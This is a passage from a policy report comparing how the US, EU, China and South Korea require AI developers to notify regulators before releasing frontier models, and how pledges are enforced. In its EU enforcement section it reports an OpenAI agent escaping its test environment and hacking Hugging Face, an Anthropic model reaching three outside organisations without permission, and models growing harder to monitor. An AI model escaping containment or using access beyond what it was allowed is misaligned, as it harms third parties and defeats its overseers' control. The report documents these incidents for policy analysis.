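Once an order was in place, the government no longer had to prove deception from the beginning. It could seek a fine for each breach of the order, and each day of a continuing breach could count as a separate offence.

In March 2018 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Facebook after reports that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of users through an app. In July 2019 the agency alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, including by misleading users about how much control they had over apps' access to their data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. The new order required a privacy review before each new product and an independent privacy committee on the board. A promise to users also led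 to a duty to notify a government agency, because the order required Facebook to report to the FTC within 30 days of discovering any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users.

The FTC could in principle take the same route with the developer. After the day-10 release, it could charge the company with deception and negotiate an order requiring 30 days of government access to every future model. The company would probably face no federal fine for the first early release, but it could for a second.

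The fine might be small, though. In 2025 the maximum was about $53,000 per violation, so if a court treated each of 20 missing days as one violation, the total would be about $1.1 million. Facebook had broken promises to millions of users, which gave the government far more violations. Breaking a promise to give one agency access may count as only a few, unless the FTC can show that the company also misled its customers.

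FTC enforcement can also come too late. The 2011 complaint covered changes that Facebook had made in 2009, and the fine came almost seven years after the first order. The FTC could still change Facebook's conduct because the company still held its users' data. But a developer that releases a model too early already has what it wanted, and competitors may overtake the model before the FTC files a complaint.

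An order also depends on the government that enforces it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan told the FTC to revisit orders that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. Olshan's *AI and Consumer Protection* reports that the FTC has since withdrawn an AI consent order because the order "unduly burdens innovation in the nascent AI industry". But Holland & Knight also find that the FTC still pursues companies for false statements about what their AI products can do. A false sales claim that the government had tested a product would fit that policy fairly well.

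### What the FTC is investigating

On 30 September 2026 a senior FTC official confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts expects the agency to compel executives to testify and produce documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). An investigation into deception could cover broken safety promises, but the FTC has not publicly identified any promise to the government as a target. It also has not said whether it has found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

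The White House accord, signed a day earlier, would be hard to enforce this way. Londono suggests that the FTC may be able to punish the companies for falling short because they made their commitments public. However, the signatories state only that they "believe each company should implement" the controls. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States says government lawyers would strike out both "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove such a statement false. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, companies also don't have to publish their audit results. The FTC might therefore have to demand the results before it could tell whether any company had fallen short.

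When Trump discussed enforcement, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors but did not mention the FTC, as Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### Investors, officials and public money

If the developer repeated its promise to investors, the investors might sue for securities fraud. They would have to prove that the developer knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important to investors, that they relied on it when trading, and that they lost money when the truth emerged. The SEC can sue without proving reliance or loss.

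Courts are sceptical of lawsuits over general ethical statements. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard investors after the company's chief executive violated its ethics code, because the court regarded the code as aspirational. A promise to give the government 30 days' notice is more concrete. Even so, investors would need evidence that managers did not intend to keep the promise when they made it. They may also have no loss to claim, since an early launch could raise the share price.

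The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over an important false statement in the company's registration documents without proving that it intended to deceive them. Anthropic has issued a prospectus for such a sale, which warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. If a developer's prospectus said that it gave the government 30 days with every model when it had already stopped doing so, investors would have a fairly strong claim. A later change of policy would not make the original statement false. Even a successful suit would only win investors money, and the model would stay on the market.

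A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a false statement to the government that could influence a federal matter. The maximum prison term is normally five years, and the statement need not be under oath. A promise can count as a false statement if the person making it never meant to keep it. In *United States v. Shah* (1995), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a contractor who had certified that he would not disclose his prices to competitors and then disclosed them.

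Breaking the 30-day promise is therefore not a crime in itself. But if a CAISSI evaluator asks on day 9 whether the launch is still three weeks away, and a manager who has already approved it for the next morning says yes, the manager may have committed a crime. The law can help keep notices honest, but it doesn't require a company to give one, so not telling the evaluator is much safer legally unless some other rule requires disclosure.

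Government purchasing gives officials more leverage. An agency that buys AI services could require 30 days of pre-release access in the contract. If the developer released the model on day 10, the agency could claim damages or, for a serious enough breach, end the contract. Officials can also bar a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years, if its conduct shows that it is not a responsible supplier. They don't need a court order to do this, and the threat may matter more than damages to a developer with large federal sales.

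The False Claims Act adds a heavier penalty when a company knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Suppose the developer billed the agency after day 10 while implying that it had met the access condition. If the breach cost the government $1 million, a court could award $3 million, plus a fine for each false invoice. An employee who knew about the false claim could sue on the government's behalf and would normally receive between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. This reward would encourage employees to report breaches that officials might otherwise miss.

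The condition must have mattered to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that when the government pays in full despite actually knowing of a breach, that is strong evidence that the condition did not matter. Here the launch was public, and if the agency knew it had come 20 days early and kept paying the invoices, the claim would probably fail. Testing agreements that involve no federal payment usually fall outside the Act.

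### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI made firmer commitments in October 2025, when it needed California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public mission. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the two states' attorneys general supervise charities, so they could demand conditions.

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires the nonprofit to give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission, a significant reduction in the nonprofit's rights as a shareholder, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The nonprofit must also give advance notice of material changes to the powers of its Safety and Security Committee, though that clause doesn't specify how many days. The committee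 can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Delaware secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

Neither state secured a requirement that OpenAI notify it of new models. OpenAI would not breach the 21-day clause by releasing a model on day 10 of a promised 30-day period. It would need to notify California only if it had, for example, reduced the committee's power to stop the launch.

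The 21-day clause is still a useful model for a release promise because it leaves the company little room to evade it. The nonprofit may not consent to a transaction until 21 days after giving notice. A notice that lacks required information does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot start the 21-day period with a vague letter. A notice that arrives on a Saturday counts from the next business day. The attorney general can hire experts to assess the transaction at the nonprofit's expense. Both sides accept the jurisdiction of a San Francisco court, and neither can end the memorandum without the other's written consent.

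A public pledge has none of these protections. But the memorandum does not specify a penalty, so a judge would have to decide what should follow a breach. It also leaves much of the oversight of releases to a committee inside OpenAI. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of the restructuring, described this as encouraging but found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

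Other states may find it hard to strike a similar bargain. *If You Run, I Will Chase*, the law firm Benesch's account of conversations with Democratic attorneys general, attributes their leverage to OpenAI's unusual structure and its need for approval. A developer that has always been an ordinary company may never need similar approval.

### Would enforcement discourage promises?

If courts punish companies for breaking pledges, companies may make fewer of them or word them more vaguely. A developer that promised the government 30 days of access before release but gave only 10 could end up in court, while one that promised no access could release its model without giving any and face none of these claims.

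Similarly, after the Nike ruling, Nike said it would not publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002 outside the company, and it did not resume public reporting until 2005. This was one company in the middle of a lawsuit, but the ruling did temporarily reduce what the public learned about it.

Law firms' advice in 2026 gives the objection some support. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments" and to check that these matched what they were telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The firm also expected more investigations from the new Congress, so liability for broken pledges was not its only concern. Its advice could lead a company to promise less, or to make sure it can keep its promises. Benesch recommended engaging early and openly with state attorneys general, which suggests that lawyers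 do not always see silence as the safest course.

OpenAI's written policies are more direct evidence. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European requirements, and California can penalize the company for breaking it. According to Not For Private Gain, it is narrower than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The older framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" and largely leaves out internal deployment. The objection predicts this difference, but that doesn't prove that fear of penalties caused it, and OpenAI has kept the older framework in force.

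Protecting companies from liability would not guarantee clearer promises, because companies were writing vague pledges, such as the White House commitments of 2023, long before anyone tried to enforce one. It would also leave officials unsure which promises they could rely on. A hospital regulator that expects 30 days to prepare for a new model may put off work that it would otherwise have started at once, so a broken promise may leave it worse off than no promise.

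The risk that enforcement will discourage companies from making promises is a reason for leniency toward a company that announces a change of policy before acting on it. It is a much weaker reason to excuse a company that keeps advertising 30 days of testing after deciding to allow only 10. If a government needs all 30 days, it should require them by law, because a company cannot escape a statutory duty by promising less.

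## What must developers tell regulators in the European Union, China and South Korea?

EU law requires developers to notify regulators of their most powerful models early, often before training begins, but lets them release a model without waiting for a response. China requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment and register before launch. South Korea requires developers of very large systems to report how they manage risk, but has delayed fines for at least a year.

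### When a European developer must notify

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Extra duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which are as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Capability is hard to judge before a model exists, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The Commission was reviewing that number in May 2026, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, but the number was still in the Act as amended that July.

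Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day its model meets the threshold or the day "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies usually know before the model meets the threshold, because they have to reserve chips for a large training run well in advance. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore call for a company to estimate the total computing before the run starts, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. A company that expects to stay below must keep track of its computing and notify if it later expects to exceed the threshold. The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

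The estimate includes the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating the company's own private training data, as well as the main training run. A company that plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run and 3 × 10^24 for the rest must notify, because the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The company may choose its own estimation method as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. It could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 for a model that took nearly 1.2 × 10^25.

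If a company distils a larger model by training a smaller one to imitate it, the count for the smaller model leaves out the computing that went into the larger one. The smaller model may therefore stay below the threshold and still be nearly as capable. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists, but it has to find out about the model first.

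The notice can be short, but it must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the company reached it. Article 52 does not require a release date, test results or a description of safeguards. Officials may therefore know that a company is training a very large model but not be told when it will be released.

Upgrading a model may not require a new notice. The Commission treats everything a company builds on the same main training run as one model. On that reading, Article 52 does not require a second notice when further training makes the model much better at hacking. This is a serious gap if the purpose is to warn officials about dangerous releases, because a threshold based on computing power reflects a model's size rather than what it has learned to do.

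A company can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The company bears the burden of proof, and it cannot rely on safeguards that it has built or plans to build. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, but the company's duties continue while it waits, so a delay does not benefit it. If a company fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company.

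### One model from training to release

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model against theft; and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The article sets no deadline for sending the risk assessment to the Commission.

The dates are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission accepted in 2025 as one way to show compliance. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory prepares two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework explains how the company looks for dangerous capabilities, what level of risk it accepts, and who in the company is responsible. The Model Report covers a single model and gives its test results, its safeguards, and the company's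 reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

Take a signatory that is about to train its first model above the threshold. On 1 February 2027 its managers approve a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and they plan to release the model on 1 September. If the company uses all the time it has, its filings fall on these dates:

| Date in 2027 | What the company does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Notifies the Commission of the model | Two weeks after it knows that the model will cross the threshold (Article 52) |
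| 15 March | Completes its Framework | Four weeks after the notice (Code) |
| 22 March | Gives the Commission the Framework | Five business days after completing it (Code) |
| 1 September | Submits the Model Report and releases the model | By the time of release (Code) |
| 22 September | Submits the full Model Report, if it has used the permitted delay | Up to 15 business days late (Code) |

The delay is available only if the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must also file an interim report on time that gives its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the risks.

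In this example, the Commission knows for 198 days that a large model is coming. But it may not receive the company's case for releasing the model until launch day, and the full evidence may take another three weeks. Officials could receive a report of a serious incident before that evidence arrives. The Code allows two days for an initial report when a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the company learned on 6 September that its model had helped to shut down a power grid, it would have to submit an initial report by 8 September, two weeks before the full Model Report was due.

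The AI Office tries to fill the gap with informal contact. In its guidelines, the European Commission encourages companies to cooperate closely with the office while they train a model. A developer that follows this advice will have discussed its tests with officials long before September, but one that says little until launch day can still meet every deadline in the table.

Companies that have not signed the Code must give the same notice on 15 February and have the same duties under Article 55. They don't have to provide the Framework or the Model Report on the Code's dates, but they must show that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with those in the Code. It also warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because it will know less about how they work. Signatories also get a smaller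 benefit, because the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Code encourages companies to sign by offering them a clear timetable and less paperwork. Its weakness is that the Commission has no fixed date for receiving a safety report from a company that has not signed.

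The Act does not require a certificate or letter of approval before a general-purpose model goes on the market, and neither Article 52 nor the Code imposes a waiting period. A company that has met its duties may release the model on 1 September even if no official has read its filings.

### What the Commission can do

European Commission officials hold what they call technical compliance dialogues with developers, which the Commission describes as its "first tool of choice". It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

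Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, according to *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's commentary on Mondaq. The Commission adopted procedural rules for such evaluations on 20 July 2026. They provide for access through APIs, which let outside software use a model, according to the law firm Sorainen. This gives the EU a right of access that the American testing agreements lack.

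*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk revealed by an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply with a request. Before making one, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the company then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, where companies under investigation can offer to change their behaviour. This process could turn a voluntary promise into an enforceable one much faster than the FTC managed with Facebook, because the Commission does not have to prove that the company deceived its customers.

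A recall cannot retrieve published weights, so the Commission would have to act before an open-weight model is released. But the Code allows developers to wait until launch day to submit the most useful document.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation, or failing to carry out a measure under Article 93.

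Before fining a company, the European Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently, share preliminary findings with it, and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These safeguards are reasonable when hundreds of millions of euros are at stake, but they mean that a fine will come well after the release that prompted it.

### The first months of enforcement

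The notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for the first year and depended on developers' voluntary cooperation until then. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, while Anthropic had not given it access to Claude Mythos Preview after four or five meetings. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although Britain has no comparable law. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

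The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. At the same time, it opened a channel for employees to report violations securely and another for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The AI Office first used the powers within weeks, sending formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but the news service MLex had already reported them on 26 August.

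A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received the information requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Most of the questions seem to have concerned copyright. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Another set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had not asked every developer because it was already in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

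The August letters appear to be binding, even though the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". For some AI products, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but for general-purpose models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. These followed two incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. The statute allowed the office to require more, whereas a government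 relying on voluntary disclosure could only have accepted those documents or asked for others.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", so a developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model still in testing. The Commission can reply that it considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main training run, and that the duty to manage risk applies from then on. If the Court of Justice sided with the developers, they would probably still have to give the early notice, since Article 52 plainly provides for some notices before training ends. But the Commission would have a weaker case for being told about anything that went wrong between the notice and the release.

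In a follow-up in November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That month, a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to support the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

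That capacity is still modest. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Accounts of the office's work up to late November describe dialogues and requests for information, but no fine and no order to withdraw a model. The powers had then been in effect for less than four months, which is too short a time to call enforcement weak. The Commission has shown that it can get a second set of answers when the first is inadequate, but not yet that it can stop a release.

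### Registration in China

China's rules apply to services rather than models. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice, this includes most chatbots and similar products open to the Chinese public. The Measures do not cover companies that use a model only internally or offer it only to customers abroad.

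The company first assesses its own service. It then applies to the cyberspace office of its province with the assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials examine the file, test the service and pass the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a registration number and adds the service to a public list. A product that only connects to a model someone else has registered goes through a simpler procedure at the local office.

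A technical standard from 2024 explains what the assessment should look for. It lists 31 risks in five groups, which include threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors put 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer, so a model that refuses almost everything can't pass.

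These tests mainly check what a service might tell the public. The standard mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons as longer-term concerns, but whether a service passes depends on the content of its answers. A model could pass and still be very good at finding flaws in software. China's strongest form of control therefore covers different dangers from those that led Europe to write Article 55.

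Developers can wait months for approval. Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after officials had cleared the first group of services. By the CAC's count, 302 services had registered by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. The total passed 700 by the end of 2025. Prior approval has slowed launches but has not prevented a large market, although the count doesn't show how many applicants gave up or changed their products to pass.

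Officials can warn the operator of an unregistered service, order it to correct the breach, and suspend the service if it refuses or the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked. Breaches are fairly easy to detect because products must display the name and registration number of the model they use. In 2025 the CAC ran a campaign against misuse of AI, and its targets included unregistered services. That June it reported action against more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products, but did not say how many were unregistered.

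### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, that also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how widely they could affect people's lives and rights. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act does not set a pre-release deadline for submitting them.

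The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to correct or stop it. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so the earliest would come in 2027. A fine this small will not influence when a large developer launches a model, but an order to stop could, though only if officials already knew enough to issue one.

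### If the regulator does not answer

Suppose the company from the earlier example files everything that all three laws require, plans to open its chatbot to the public on 1 September, and hears nothing back. It may go ahead in the EU, but silence does not mean that the Commission has approved the model or given up the right to act later. It may also go ahead in South Korea, because the Act does not require it to wait for the ministry's reply.

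In China, a company whose service falls within the rule needs a registration number before it can launch. Chinese officials call the procedure a filing, but it works as a consent requirement. A separate Chinese regulation on algorithms gives officials 30 working days to register a complete filing, but it does not treat silence as approval. If officials are too busy to act, the launch is therefore delayed in China but can go ahead in the European Union.

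## What do American laws and bills require before a release?

American laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish information by the day of release, rather than warn a government beforehand. A 2023 federal requirement gave officials information earlier, but it ended in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and a bill in Congress would replace many of their requirements.

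### The federal duty that lapsed

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very powerful models. The order set the threshold at 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their current and planned training, how they protected model weights against theft, and what happened when testers tried to make the models do dangerous things.

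Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president secure what the country needs for its defence. Section 705 lets the government demand records and testimony from companies. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies to report each quarter whether they were carrying out a covered training run or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. For example, a company that decided in March to start a run in July would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April. If it received the questions on 1 May, its answers would have been due on 31 May, a month before the run began.

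Officials would therefore have known about a model before it existed, but the rule would not have given them the power to delay its release. The bureau never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, so the reporting duty ended without a vote in Congress.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places more requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

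A developer must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments. A developer can publish the report on the day of release, in which case California's officials will see it at the same time as the public.

SB 53 comes closer to advance notice in its rules on internal deployment. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary could alert officials to a powerful model months before launch, but the law does not require it to include a release date.

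New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The main difference is that developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident in New York and 15 days in California. The state may receive an incident report before a model's release, but only if something goes wrong during testing.

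Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. According to CSIS, it has the same core as the California and New York laws but also requires outside evaluation. Legislators in those two states considered that requirement but dropped it, so developers there need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Compulsory evaluation can produce better evidence about a model, but officials have time to act on it only if they receive the results before release.

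### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The leading federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July. Much of its structure comes from the state laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same computing threshold, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same computing threshold, with two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending |
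| Before or at release | Public transparency report by release | Public transparency report by release | Public transparency report by release |
| Internal deployment | Risk summary to the state every three months or on another schedule | Similar summary to the state | Risk summary to Commerce every three months or on an agreed schedule |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are at imminent risk |
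| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

Any developer above the computing threshold would have to publish the transparency report and report incidents. A developer is "large" under the bill if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they followed it. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the Commerce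 Department.

Large developers would have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. The requirement resembles a licence, but the filing covers the company's addresses, owners and contact people, not the model. A company that registered in January could release three models that year without filing a separate advance notice for any of them.

The bill requires no waiting period before deployment. Giving a model to an outside party does not count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company could let partners test a model for weeks before it had to issue a transparency report. If a deployment were confidential and had security implications, the company could delay publishing the report but would have to send it to the Commerce Department by the time it deployed the model.

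The licensed auditor is the most likely source of an early warning. It would have access to the company's systems and staff, and its work would cover internal deployment. It would report to Commerce and the company at least every six months, and again within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

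The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Suppose a very large developer plans a release for 1 March, and its auditor concludes on 20 February that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The referral is due by 23 February, so the secretary could stop the launch. If the auditor reaches the same conclusion on 5 March, the model is already public, and the referral is due by 8 March.

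In the second case, a provisional order served on 9 March would take effect immediately. The secretary would normally first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger was too imminent. The company would have until 19 March to request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The order would lapse on 23 April unless the secretary had replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding.

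An order would cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order excluded them, later models trained substantially on that model's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them to evade it, but not an unrelated person who had downloaded weights that the developer published on 1 March.

The bill therefore gives the government strong power to stop a release but no reliable way to learn about one in time. Congress could fix this by requiring the transparency report and the auditor's current assessment of the model 30 days before deployment.

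Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public, including employees, could report a safety incident confidentially. But if no incident had occurred, this would not clearly cover an engineer who knew that the company had falsified a transparency report.

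### Proposals for a decision before release

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the draft that preceded it requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. He proposes mandatory vetting by CAISI or licensed private auditors. Developers could not release a model that failed, though any decision would be time-limited and reversible where possible. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first.

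Sexton says a government agency could take years to act and would be open to pressure from the White House, while private auditors depend on fees from the companies they judge and would find it harder to obtain classified information. Either way, he wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year. Vetting that a model must pass is a consent requirement whether an official or an auditor makes the decision, although Sexton says he does not want the government to have a "standing veto".

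Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed something similar on 7 October. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), developers should not release covered models until an independent audit confirms that they meet federal safety standards, which NIST would write. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that developers would also have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need.

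An auditor applying a published standard would have less discretion than an official deciding whether a model was "safe". But Cantwell's plan depends on NIST writing measurable standards for dangers such as loss of human control, and updating them as models improve. If the standards were vague, auditors would have to judge for themselves whether a model was safe.

### Where the bills stand after the elections

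None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to its Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said the House could vote in December on a package that included the bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). OpenAI backed the bill's independent audit requirement that month but did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

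In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. She published a summary on 19 November but not the full text. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

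Neither Third Way's memo nor Cantwell's set of principles has been introduced as a bill. Cantwell's proposal now has better prospects, though, because she could chair the Commerce Committee again under the new majority.

### Can Washington override the states?

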